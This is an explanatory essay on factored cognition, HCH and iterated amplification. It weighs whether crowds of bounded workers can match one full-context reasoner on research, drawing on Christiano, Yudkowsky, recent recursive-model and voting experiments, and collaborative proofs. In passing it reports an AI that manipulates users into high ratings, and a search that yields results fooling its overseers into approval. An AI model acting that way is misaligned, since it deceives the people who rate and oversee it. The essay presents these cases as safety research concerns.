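# Can research-level work be done by workers who each see only a small part of it?

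## The claim and what "holistic understanding" can mean

Factored cognition means solving a hard thinking task by splitting it into small tasks, each of which someone can do without knowing the rest. Researchers in AI safety took up the idea in the 2010s because several of their proposals for trustworthy AI depend on it. Under those proposals, many bounded workers share a hard problem, and no single mind works through all of it. A bounded worker may be a person or a running copy of a language model (a program that learns from a large body of text to continue any text it receives). Either way, the worker reads a short brief, works for a short time, returns an answer and keeps no memory of the task afterwards.

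The main objection on grounds of ability is that research cannot be divided this way. Choosing a promising question, designing a machine or writing a book seems to take a grasp of the whole problem, which a person who sees one page of it lacks. Critics expect a full-context reasoner, meaning one person or model that keeps the whole problem and all its own earlier work in view, to do better than a crowd of bounded workers. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "a grasp of the whole" means, and people use the phrase in at least four ways.

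### Factored cognition, HCH and iterated amplification

*Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit research group Ought, starts with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes with a computer, a person can look up facts, do sums and weigh a few considerations, but cannot learn enough physics to describe a field theory in which supersymmetry breaks spontaneously. Suppose this person can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers arrive at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If every copy also has 100 assistants, the second layer holds 10,000 people and the third a million. Ought asks what such a tree of people could and could not do.

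Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, extended the tree to infinite depth. His *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes a man, Hugh, with a question-answering machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who consults another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this HCH, an acronym that contains itself. Nobody could build it, but it serves as an ideal for real systems to approximate. He considered it the best available way to define "a human's enlightened judgment", but did not know whether buildable versions would be as capable as the learning systems underneath them.

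The endless chain produces nothing if every Hugh passes the question on. To avoid this, a commenter under Christiano's post proposed that Hugh answer any question he can and split the rest into smaller ones. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would settle it and ask for a proof of each. The copy who receives lemma A might see that three smaller lemmas would settle A, and so on until a copy receives a lemma easy enough to prove directly. Copies then pass their answers back up. Copies in separate branches never talk to each other, so they may prove the same useful lemma thousands of times.

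Iterated amplification trains a model towards that ideal without running the tree. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a human expert H and a model X. To answer a question, H asks copies of X a fixed number of helpful sub-questions, one at a time, and then writes a final answer. The researchers train X to produce that final answer from the original question alone, and H repeats the process with the improved X. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a human who answers a question with access to a model M, and describes the same loop as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

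At first X answers at random, so H in effect works alone and X learns the simple answers. H can then use those answers to give slightly better ones. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an enormous team of copies of H, although only one layer of that team ever works at a time. Christiano and his co-authors illustrate how a question is split with the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. H asks how the designs compare in usefulness and cost, and what risks they carry. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the construction question splits into finding comparable projects and estimating how this one differs.

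Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program in place of H. X learned the puzzles almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues say these results don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. The method remained a research direction rather than a finished algorithm. A LessWrong user who asked *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* had read a March 2021 article by Christiano as a sign that he had moved on to a different scheme.

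Safety researchers like short, isolated steps because a person can read them. Ought's primer, also called *Factored Cognition*, contrasts process-based systems, in which people supervise the reasoning steps, with outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only final results. Training on results goes wrong when nobody can judge the results well. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that learns to maximise the satisfaction its users report and ends up manipulating them into high ratings. A worker who reads one page, writes one paragraph and forgets has little room for a private plan, and the messages between workers leave a record that people can inspect. But this benefit depends on the work being good enough. If a full-context reasoner designs better drugs and writes better software than any crowd of bounded workers can, companies and governments have a strong reason to use it even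 though the crowd is safer. The crowd would also be bad at inspecting the stronger system, which matters because the plan in the 2020 overview includes having Amp(M) check M during training.

### Choosing a house with 180,000 copies of yourself

The factored cognition hypothesis is that any task can be broken down into smaller and smaller tasks until each is small enough for one bounded worker. Its use in AI safety requires this to be true of nearly all the tasks that matter, though not of every task. The tasks that matter include judging whether an AI's proposal is good.

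Some tasks can plainly be done by workers who each see only a small part. Suppose a buyer is willing to live in any of 300 cities. Each city has 30 neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has 20 features worth judging, such as safety, price per square metre and whether one can walk to the shops. A person with decades to spare could visit them all. With enough copies of themselves, the buyer could instead send 180,000 copies to judge one feature of one neighbourhood each. Another 9,000 copies would each read the 20 findings about one neighbourhood and write an overall verdict. More copies would then compare the verdicts in pairs, as in a tennis tournament, until one neighbourhood was left after 14 rounds. No copy would have read more than a page or two, and the choice should be about as good as if one person had visited every neighbourhood.

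It works because the safety of a street in one city doesn't affect the price of a flat in another, so each copy can finish without hearing from the others. Features of the same neighbourhood do affect each other, since a long walk to the shops matters less with a bus stop at the door, but the copy that writes the verdict has all 20 findings on one page. The copies also share the buyer's tastes, which would be hard to put in a brief.

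Even this case has a weakness, because somebody listed the 20 features before the search began. The traveller might discover in the fortieth town that morning light in the kitchen matters more than anything on the list, then look at every later town differently and perhaps go back to some earlier ones. The 180,000 copies can't adjust their search this way unless one of them adds an unrequested remark and a copy higher up notices it.

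### Four things a grasp of the whole can be

Some questions involve more facts than fit in one worker's brief but are still easy to divide. Suppose a manager wants to know whether a supplier may raise prices in the third year of a 300-page contract. Three hundred workers can each read a page and copy out every sentence about prices, and one more worker can read those sentences. Christiano and colleagues planned for this case. In their scheme, H never reads the whole text but looks at small parts of it when needed, in the hope that questions break down until they depend on isolated facts. A single pass can miss things. If page 4 defines "price" to exclude transport surcharges, the worker on page 212 cannot tell whether a surcharge clause counts. A second pass fixes that, once somebody has collected the definitions and attached them to the pages that use them. Volume therefore requires more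 workers and more passes, but on its own it gives the objection very little support. The question "what are our largest risks under this contract?" raises a different problem, because a risk often comes from two clauses that are harmless apart.

**Dependence between parts** means that the right choice in one part depends on choices made in another. Suppose an online shop displays a price as 1999 euros instead of 19.99. A worker gets the ten lines of code that fetch the price and the instruction "this returns the wrong amount, fix it". Dividing by 100 there corrects the display but breaks the tax calculation in another file, which uses the same ten lines and expects cents. There are only a few relevant facts, but the worker lacks one of them and has no way of knowing that it is missing.

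The worker could guard against this too, by asking for a list of every place that uses those lines or by running the shop's automatic tests. Christiano and colleagues point out that copies need not work at the same time, so a later worker can read what an earlier one decided. Working in order is not enough when two parts depend on each other, as when somebody else is rewriting the tax calculation at the same time to suit the display. Then the workers must revise the two parts in turn several times, or one worker must see both. The commenter who gave Hugh his rule for splitting anticipated such circular dependence, and suggested that Hugh could pass down the full chain of questions above him, so that a copy lower in the tree could see that A depended on B, B on C, and C on A.

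People who say that research takes a feel for the problem often mean something like **a skill that nobody can put into words**. A wine taster can take a sip and name the grape and the region. If asked how, she mentions pepper or wet stone, but nobody can learn to do it by reading her notes. This limits what a brief can carry, but it doesn't harm a system of bounded workers as long as the taster is one of them. She needs only a glass, the question "which grape?" and half a minute. It does cause harm when the skill has to draw on more than a brief can hold, as when a cellar master blends from 40 barrels and compares each with her memory of the others. It also causes harm when the rules exclude the skill. Christiano has considered strict forms of amplification in which each person may read only a few words at a time, to protect against texts that could manipulate a reader. That rule would exclude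 the taster's skill, because she has to taste the wine.

**A new concept that the question does not mention.** A stone falls roughly 5t² metres in t seconds. Someone who lived before calculus and wanted its speed exactly one second after release could ask for average speeds over shorter and shorter stretches. Between second 1 and second 1 + h the average speed is

(5(1 + h)² − 5) / h = 10 + 5h metres per second.

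Workers return average speeds of 10.5 over a tenth of a second, 10.05 over a hundredth and 10.005 over a thousandth. Whoever reads the three numbers will correctly answer 10. In another branch, a worker asked to find the slope of the curve y = 5x² at x = 1 does the same calculation and also gets 10. Nobody has invented calculus, because neither question contains the idea that finding a speed and finding a slope are the same operation, which applies to other curves and can be reversed to find areas. Nobody above the workers can have that idea if both return only the number, but somebody might if they return their working and both answers happen to reach the same reader.

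Critics and defenders differ widely about this last case. A commenter asked Christiano for the hardest problem that HCH could solve if each person had one day, ten questions to the layer below, and ten layers in all. Christiano guessed that such a tree could go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass each other pointers (references to long documents that they need not read themselves). He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter answered that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus. A full tree of that size holds about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years, so it has plenty of labour. The doubt is whether anyone is in a position to have the idea on any one of those days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Christiano's approach, raised the same doubt in *Challenges to Christiano's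 capability amplification proposal*, using the example of inventing Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

### What a worker is told and what a worker already knows

The bounds limit what the worker reads for the job, how long they work on it and what they remember of it, but not their prior education. A tax lawyer who gets one paragraph and ten minutes can still draw on twenty years of practice. A language model that gets the same paragraph can draw on what it learned in training, which for a large model includes a good deal of the law and most of the textbooks. The commenter's remark about calculus therefore applies to Hugh, who has to learn the subject in a day, but hardly at all to a model that learned it before the job began.

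Yudkowsky deliberately removed this help. His agents run for at most one day and start out knowing only basic arithmetic, though they are bright enough to understand algebra by evening. In the same essay, he doubts that any number of workers with an IQ of 90 who each live for a day would invent fire or the wheel. These conditions are relevant because, as Yudkowsky understood the plan, Christiano meant to begin with agents less clever than an average person and end with a system far more capable than any person. At some point in that progression, the workers would need concepts that no training text contains.

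A worker can know a field's methods and standard results before joining a project, but not the project's recent developments. Perhaps a reagent was contaminated, the third approach failed for a particular reason, or the person in charge has begun to doubt the research question. The worker can learn these things only from a brief. When people complain that a clever newcomer "lacks context", they usually mean this kind of knowledge, which a better education would not supply.

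Iterated amplification does let a worker learn some of what it would otherwise have to be told. In each round, X learns to give immediately, on its own, the answers that H and several copies of X had to work out together, so it no longer needs the briefs the group used. Christiano and colleagues add that the training questions must be broad enough to cover the sub-questions as well as the questions people care about. Training on such general questions makes the model a better worker, but it still has to be told what happened the day before.

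### The argument and the three strengths of its third premise

With "global grasp" as the name for whatever understanding of the whole the critic has in mind, the objection runs as follows.

1. Research-level work needs a global grasp of the problem.
2. No bounded worker can hold a global grasp.
3. Briefs and answers cannot carry that grasp from one worker to another, or rebuild it from pieces.
4. So no arrangement of bounded workers matches a full-context reasoner.

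Yudkowsky's essay comes close to this. Christiano had described to him people who live for a single day and pass around each other's phone numbers, while nobody has any concept of the global picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who produces Chinese sentences by following rules and understands none of them. His complaint was in large part about safety, since the workers' good intentions cannot steer a process that none of them understands. He also did not see how a large number of not very bright agents could add up to a powerful understanding, unless they were blindly running a program that had it. In reply to a related point, Christiano said the disagreement was about how far cognitive work decomposes, and he hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and testing them.

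The four-step argument is valid only if "global grasp" means the same thing throughout. If it means the wine taster's skill, premise 2 is false, because a bounded worker can have that skill. If it means knowing a large number of facts, premise 2 is true almost by definition, but the example of the 300 contract readers makes premise 3 look weak. The argument is strongest if it means knowing how the parts depend on each other, or having a concept that nobody has formed before, because all three premises are then somewhat plausible.

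Some people also doubt premise 1. Christiano and colleagues observe that human organisations often do far better than individuals, and they take this as support for their method. This support is weaker than it looks, because ten engineers on a good team spend months explaining things to one another, until their understanding of the job largely overlaps. If a hundred people replaced them, each with a tenth of the time, most of that overlap would be lost, and perhaps the team's advantage over individuals would be too.

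The conclusion is also not quite what a critic of iterated amplification needs. According to Christiano and colleagues, one round succeeds if H and several copies of X do better than a single copy of X, and a gain of 10% is enough. A group could do much worse than a full-context reasoner and still pass that test. But the gains have to continue each round until X is as good as the full-context reasoner. X learns only from what the group produces, so if there is a level that groups of bounded workers cannot get past, X cannot get past it either.

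The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which people assert with very different strength. Some mean that no number of workers could carry or rebuild the grasp. This is hard to defend, because clerks who each carry out one tiny instruction can together run any computer program. If some program could do research, so could the clerks, though it would take them absurdly long. Yudkowsky's challenge excludes this solution by requiring the group to manage without "just operating a Turing machine that operates an AGI", that is, without executing by hand a program that already has general intelligence.

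A more moderate critic says that it costs too much. Suppose a job contains W minutes of real work, each worker has T minutes, and each needs c minutes to catch up on what the others have done. The job then takes W/(T − c) workers. For 40 hours of work in 15-minute turns, the bill looks like this:

| Minutes spent catching up | Workers | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 240 | 60 |
| 10 | 480 | 120 |
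| 14 | 2,400 | 600 |
| 15 | no number is enough | – |

As catching up takes more of each worker's turn, the total work needed rises slowly at first and then without limit, and catching up tends to take longer as the notes pile up. Ought ran into this kind of trouble in its relay experiment, in which people handed half-finished programming puzzles from one to the next. Christiano and colleagues concede that solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than treating the problem holistically. They answer that the inefficient group has to work only while it produces training examples. Afterwards X answers alone, and may well have learned to treat the problem as a whole. This is a good answer to the worry about waste, but it fails if catching up takes longer than a worker's whole turn, because the group then can't produce examples for X to learn from.

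In the mildest form of premise 3, a good, practical way to split the problem exists, but nobody knows how to find it without first understanding the problem. With the one-line bug, for example, anyone who could have written the right brief ("change the display and leave the cents alone, the tax calculation needs them") had already solved it. The toy experiments of 2018 did not test whether this difficulty can be overcome, because the researchers wrote the splits themselves. Christiano and his co-authors expect that a sufficiently able X could also take over the choice of sub-questions. That may work, but the same difficulty may recur, since a worker who must decide how to divide a problem also needs a brief about it. A failed experiment with people is evidence only against the splits they tried. A method that produced good splits across a wide range of research problems would refute the mild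 form.

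## What a group of small workers can do that none of them understands

The strongest form of premise 3 implies that bounded workers could never do research-level work, however many there are. The clerks who run a computer program by hand already cast doubt on this, but they share a filing cabinet, so one can write a number on a card and another can read it an hour later. The copies of Hugh in HCH share no records, and everything except their answers disappears, so one might expect them to be able to do less than the clerks.

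In principle, a group of small workers can do work that none of them understands as a whole. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove this for copies of a language model in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, provided that each copy can read the original problem and has a little working space left over.

### Asking instead of remembering

Yang and colleagues give the model two extra commands. With "call", it pauses and gives a sub-question to a fresh copy of itself. With "return", the copy sends back its answer, and the system deletes the rest of the copy's work. Copies can call further copies, forming a tree much like HCH. The researchers then set a limit, S, on how much text each copy can see at once, and work out which yes-or-no problems the whole tree can solve.

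| Arrangement, with at most S in view at any time | What it can solve |
|---|---|
| One model writes until its view is full | Everything that takes about S steps, nothing that takes much more than S² |
| One model summarises its work and carries on | Everything a computer can solve with about S of memory |
| Copies call copies, to a fixed depth | The same as summarising |
| Copies call copies, to any depth | Everything that takes a number of steps exponential in S |

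A model that summarises is like a person with one whiteboard, who can work for years but has to erase whatever doesn't fit. She can't do a job that needs a billion digits at once. Yang and colleagues prove that no other way of managing a single whiteboard beats summarising. A deep tree of workers can handle the billion digits, because each worker only has to give the position of the digit it is asking about, and 30 binary digits are enough to number a billion positions. Most computer scientists believe that deep trees can solve problems a single whiteboard can't, though nobody has proved this for every size of S.

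The proof works by asking questions about a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. The machine has a long tape of squares, a head that stands on one square, and a short table of rules. At each step the head reads its square, and the rules determine what it writes there, which way it moves and what state the machine goes into. No worker in the tree holds the tape. Instead, workers answer questions such as "what symbol is in square p after t steps?" To answer this, a worker asks where the head stood one step earlier. If the head was elsewhere, the square hasn't changed, so the worker asks the same question about step t − 1 and passes on the reply. If the head was on square p, the worker asks what state the machine was in and what symbol it read, looks up the rule and returns the symbol that the rule writes. Each question leads to questions about earlier steps,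 until a worker can read the answer off the original input.

A machine can add one to a binary number, written lowest digit first, with two rules. If the head reads 1, it writes 0 and moves right. If it reads 0, it writes 1 and stops. In three steps this turns 110 (three) into 001 (four). One worker is asked what is in square 1 at the end. After two steps the head was on square 3, so the last step could not have changed square 1, and the worker asks a second worker what was there after two steps. After one step the head was on square 2, so the second worker asks a third what was there after one step. The head started on square 1 and read a 1, so it wrote a 0. The third worker answers 0, and the other two pass that answer back. None of them saw the tape change or needed to know that the machine was adding one.

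This refutes the claim of impossibility, but every worker in the proof reads the whole original problem. The tree divides only the work of solving it, so the result does not cover workers who each see one page of a 300-page contract. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that when the answer is hidden in a long text, recursion helps only once a worker has the relevant passage in view.

The workers also ask the same questions repeatedly. The number of questions can grow almost fourfold with each step of the machine. For a machine that takes 20 steps, the upper limit is about a trillion questions, only a few hundred of them different. A shared store of past answers, which is what the clerks' filing cabinet is, would prevent this repetition, but the basic arrangement doesn't have one.

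More seriously, the tree needs the machine's table of rules before it starts, so the theorem doesn't help anyone who still has to find a program for doing research.

Their experiments show the same dependence on a method that already exists. One of the training puzzles concerns scientists who may or may not join a project. The conditions are that Alice joins or Carol stays out; Alice stays out or Carol joins; at least one of them joins; and at least one stays out. The model tries the case where Alice joins and calls a copy of itself to check it. Carol would then have to both join and stay out, so the copy returns "no". The model tries the case where Alice stays out, gets another "no", and answers that the conditions cannot all hold.

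After training on such searches, a model with 3 billion parameters solved 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of a hard class that it had not seen in training, where a guess is right half the time. GPT-4o, with ordinary prompts, solved 70%, 55% and 49%. The comparison favors the recursive model, because only that model was trained on such searches. Yang and colleagues ran a fairer test on 4 × 4 Go, training the same tiny model on the same solved positions in three formats. On positions that needed longer searches than those in training, the version with separate copies predicted every step of the correct search 38.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the version that kept summaries and 1.0% for the one that wrote a single transcript. In both experiments, an ordinary solver program wrote the searches that the model learned to follow.

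### A million steps, and a puzzle of 195

Even when somebody supplies the method, a wrong answer low in the tree can ruin everything above it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a single long chain of reasoning has the same weakness. A worker who is right 99% of the time makes a first mistake after about 100 steps on average, so a long job seems bound to fail unless somebody catches the mistakes.

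Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, caught errors by voting. Their test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution did well up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

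In Meyerson's system, each worker makes one move. Its brief contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new position. Several workers answer independently until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single worker is right with probability p, and there is one rival wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

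For workers who are right 99% of the time, the formula gives these figures for the 20-disk puzzle:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a wrong move wins | Wrong moves to expect | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically none |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically none |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

The lead an answer needs to win the vote grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting takes many more answers when each worker does many steps at once, because two long answers rarely match exactly. This advantage of small pieces over one long effort doesn't depend on anyone understanding the puzzle.

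Meyerson and colleagues ran the puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model that made fewer mistakes per move than the workers in the table, and required a lead of three votes. They discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, because confused reasoning tended to produce such answers. All 1,048,575 moves were correct, although one took 18 rounds of voting.

Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy into every brief and decided beforehand what counted as a step. In their terms, they tested execution and left insight for later. For this puzzle the omission is fairly small, since models that get no strategy usually propose the same one. In a preliminary extension, workers also proposed ways to split a task in two and voted on the proposals, with promising results on multiplying long numbers. The researchers leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can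 split this finely, or for which finding the split would take too long.

Voting also needs the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) describe a much shorter puzzle that doesn't always meet this condition. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces face each other along a row with one empty cell, and the player must swap the two sides by sliding and jumping pieces. With 13 pieces a side, this takes 195 moves. Every worker again had the strategy, and on most moves almost no workers made a mistake. On a few moves, though, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, so adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. The next worker then received a false position and had no earlier one to compare it with. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

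When the model made a mistake, it had usually chosen the right move but left out a piece while copying a long row of identical red ones. Other models made mistakes on different moves, so a mixed group might have done better.

When the workers' answers for a move disagree, Pushkin and Abbé's system asks for runs of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before it. It discards any run that contradicts the moves already made and takes a vote among the rest. With this method o4-mini solved the 13-piece puzzle in 76% of runs, whereas isolated workers, even with voting, could not reliably solve puzzles with more than 11 pieces. Token use (tokens are words or parts of words) rose from about 1.5 million per solution to about 7 million. With 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when it started there, and every time in the sample when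 it started two moves earlier. The isolated worker already had the full strategy but lacked a little recent history, which is easy to add to a brief once somebody knows that it helps.

Older and weaker models also did better when somebody supplied the steps. EleutherAI, an open research group, gave GPT-3 sums with nested brackets. It got 66% of the simplest ones right when its worked examples showed each intermediate step, against 15% when they showed only answers. On sums nested three levels deep, the figures were 17% and under 2%. On multiple-choice word problems, GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22% with or without worked solutions, and guessing would score 20%. EleutherAI attributed this partly to messy data and partly to worked solutions that skipped steps between the words and the calculation. GPT-3 is far behind current models, but the step it could not make, from words to calculation,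 is the one that was done for the workers in the puzzle experiments.

In most practical systems, the model has to divide the task itself, and a bad division is hard to catch by voting on single steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), a diagnosis of where language-model systems break down on long tasks, includes a category of failure in which the model understands the goal but divides it into steps that are wrong, incomplete or badly ordered. Each step looks reasonable, and by the time the problem shows, it may be too late to recover. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such systems, dividing a task more finely does not always help, because an elaborate plan can give guidance for a step that doesn't fit the situation when the step is carried out.

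### Inventing a method that nobody has yet

In Yudkowsky's challenge, the workers are not given a method. Christiano had asked him to name something that a system of amplified people could not do. Yudkowsky wanted an example with no crisp algorithm and no everyday metaphor, and chose the invention of Hessian-free optimisation, a technique already somewhat out of date in 2018.

To train a neural network, a computer adjusts a long list of numbers, called weights, to reduce a measure of error, called the loss. The usual method calculates how steeply the loss rises with each weight and takes a small step downhill. But the slope alone doesn't determine how far a weight should move. For example, if the loss is a² + 10b², with weights a = 10 and b = 1, the slopes are 2a = 20 and 20b = 20. The usual method moves both weights by the same amount, although a is ten units from its best value, 0, and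 b is only one unit away. Dividing each slope by its curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes, corrects this. The curvature is 2 for a and 20 for b, so the division gives 10 and 1, exactly the distances the weights need to move.

The curvatures for a million weights form a table called the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion in all. Hessian-free optimisation avoids building this table. The computer shifts the weights slightly in some direction, recalculates the slopes and finds how much they changed. In the example, raising both weights by 1 changes the slopes from (20, 20) to (22, 40). The difference, (2, 20), is what the table would have given for that direction. A standard procedure uses a series of such differences to work out a good step.

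Anybody who knows algebra can do these subtractions. Inventing the method requires realising that the table matters only for its effect on a direction, which is hard without knowing what the table is. Yudkowsky's agents get only as far as algebra in their one day, and if one leaves notes for the next, that agent also has to start from arithmetic and learn enough to understand them. A self-taught genius such as the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan might get further in a day, but one can't plan on having a workforce of such people.

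The theorem about recursive models does not answer this. It shows that the agents could run a program that invents Hessian-free optimisation, but Yudkowsky ruled out that solution. He compared an agent in that role to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

Workers can understand more than the dog does without understanding everything. A brief can explain in a paragraph that "slope" means how fast the loss changes and "curvature" means how fast the slope changes, and give a rule for each. Its reader can then reason about slope and curvature without being able to derive the rules, much as mathematicians use theorems whose proofs they have never read. A long series of such briefs might reach the method with each worker understanding one step, though Yudkowsky's condition leaves it unclear whether that group is operating a machine it does not understand. The weakness is that whoever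 writes the paragraph must already know that slope and curvature are the useful ideas.

A blind search doesn't need such an author. Workers could try thousands of variations on a training method and keep whichever reduces the loss fastest, which requires comparing numbers but no calculus. Yudkowsky himself raised this kind of search as a danger. If the group searches for whatever its own members approve of, a search more powerful than they are will turn up results that fool them into approving. Christiano agreed that well-meaning people could carry out such a search together, and that his approach works only if the group gets more capable without one.

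Christiano wanted to settle the question of ability by experiment, but not with this example, since the machine learning of 2018 was nowhere near inventing algorithms. He expected such systems to do things he considered harder than Hessian-free optimisation, but wasn't sure what Yudkowsky would accept as harder. He conceded that amplification cannot do better than letting the human think for as long as they like. He thought this limit was high enough, because he expected people, even those with little time each, to eventually reach good enough answers.

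### Where the understanding sits

The man in Searle's room produces excellent Chinese, but he could not use it to order a dish he would like, because he doesn't know which symbols concern food. Yudkowsky thought good people inside a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" would be just as helpless. Even if they were allowed to depart from the rules whenever they saw fit, they would not know which departure would help, because nobody who carries out one step of Hessian-free optimisation can tell what the finished network is for.

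William Saunders, who also wrote about HCH, attributed the understanding to the people who design the workers' instructions. He described three ways to imagine Bob, the person in HCH. In the first, Bob is a hired stranger who sees one question, thinks briefly and uses his common sense. In the second, a lookup table replaces Bob entirely. A research team led by Alice fills it with 100 million possible questions and, for each one, the sub-questions to ask and code to combine the answers. In the third, Alice's team writes a manual on how to split questions, and Bob studies and applies it. He then does the job of a table too large to write down, much as a translator does the job of a list pairing every ten-word English sentence with its German equivalent.

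Saunders doubted that Bob's good sense alone would keep a very large system safe, since the strangers might hand control to a dangerous process without noticing. With the table or the manual, Alice's team can study the whole design beforehand. A reader objected that this loses much of HCH's original appeal, because researchers again have to foresee every important error of reasoning before the system runs. Saunders partly agreed. A person with a manual can still understand a question with a typing error, which the table could not handle, but some process has to be able to correct every way the reasoning can go wrong.

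The lookup table also shows how little the work depends on individual workers' understanding. Its entries understand nothing, but its answers are as good as Bob's if Alice's team has chosen the entries well. In research, choosing them is the hard part, because Alice's team has to know which 100 million questions will come up in a field where the important questions are still unknown.

### Groups that know more than their members

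Human science has milder cases, in which every member of a group understands part of the work and nobody understands all of it. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper on the lifetime of a type of subatomic particle. It had 99 authors, because no individual had the time or the range of skills to do the whole experiment, and some of them would not have known how others arrived at a given number. Hardwig saw two ways to describe this. Either a person can know something when only other people understand the evidence for it, or the group knows something that none of its members knows. On either description, the members have to trust one another. But every author was presumably a physicist who could have explained what the experiment measured and why it mattered, so they all shared an outline of the plan and divided only the evidence.

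The classification of finite simple groups is a larger case, from mathematics. A group in mathematics is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, somewhat as primes are of whole numbers, and the theorem lists every finite simple group. About a hundred mathematicians proved it in several hundred articles, most of them published from the 1950s to the early 1980s. The articles total more than 10,000 pages, and hardly anyone has read them all.

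In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step programme for finishing the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. He and a few others, Michael Aschbacher above all, kept track of what remained. Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one large case depended on a manuscript that its author had never finished. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with more than a thousand pages of new argument. For two decades the mathematicians involved had treated the result as proved when it wasn't, and only people with an unusually wide view of the work could have seen the gap. The classification is evidence that a proof can be too large for any one person to take in. It is weak evidence about workers who forget, because the people with that wide view had spent their careers on the subject, remembered their earlier work and could answer questions about it.

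Computer-checked proofs come closer to bounded work. In late 2023 Terence Tao and a group of volunteers translated a new proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof was of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets of numbers that produce few new members when their elements are added together. Tao had just proved it with Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners. The organisers posted a "blueprint" online that broke the proof into small lemmas and showed which lemmas relied on which. Volunteers each claimed a lemma, and the job took about three weeks.

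A volunteer could prove a lemma without following the rest, because a formal statement contains every assumption that its prover may use. The checker also removes most of the need for trust that Hardwig described. Still, Tao and his co-authors had a complete proof before the volunteers started, and people who understood that proof wrote the blueprint. A volunteer who finds that a lemma is false as written can report it, but somebody who knows the lemma's purpose has to decide what should replace it.

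A similar project began in December 2020, when Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his own theorems because he had lingering doubts about the proof. Johan Commelin and others finished the check in July 2022. Scholze had the plan for the proof but an incomplete grasp of the whole, and the team supplied the missing confidence by verifying small pieces.

In all these cases the workers could do their parts without knowing the plan, but someone knew it. Someone may know the plan even if no one in the group can judge what the work is for. The workers in the Tower of Hanoi experiment solved the puzzle, though none of them had any reason to want the disks moved. Meyerson and colleagues count such narrowness as a benefit for safety, because a worker with a tiny task is easier to confine and audit, and many such workers find it harder to conspire. But narrowness also leaves a worker unable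 to notice that the whole job does harm or is no longer worth doing.

Judging a result can take much less work than producing it. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement is the conjecture people cared about, but she can do that by reading a page or so of definitions and ignoring the lemmas. Most research results can't be checked from so little. If someone asks a tree of workers for the best treatment for a disease, they get back a recommendation, and whether it is good may depend on a doubt that a worker far down the tree had but left out of its answer.

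## Experiments that split a problem between people

In the puzzle experiments, the workers received a strategy before they began. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought used programming puzzles, reading tests and reviews to study what happens when people who each see little of a problem also have to find the strategy.

### Ten minutes per player

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, suggested the first game. A player gets a hard programming problem, works on it for ten minutes and emails the next player whatever seems useful. His example was a puzzle about cube numbers whose digits can be rearranged to make other cubes. He was 75% confident that he could solve it in five hours, but expected to make almost no progress in ten minutes. He guessed that building ordinary web pages this way would take less than twice as long as usual, because the steps come in an obvious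 order.

Ben Goldhaber ran the game for Ought from September to November 2018. He took the problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require a short program. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each problem Goldhaber used would have taken one of the players 20 to 90 minutes to solve alone. In the relay, the first player saw only the problem, made notes in a shared document and wrote code in a shared editor. A new player took over the notes and code every ten minutes until someone computed the right answer, which the website checks automatically.

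The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people. After 48 hours of work, they had solved four.

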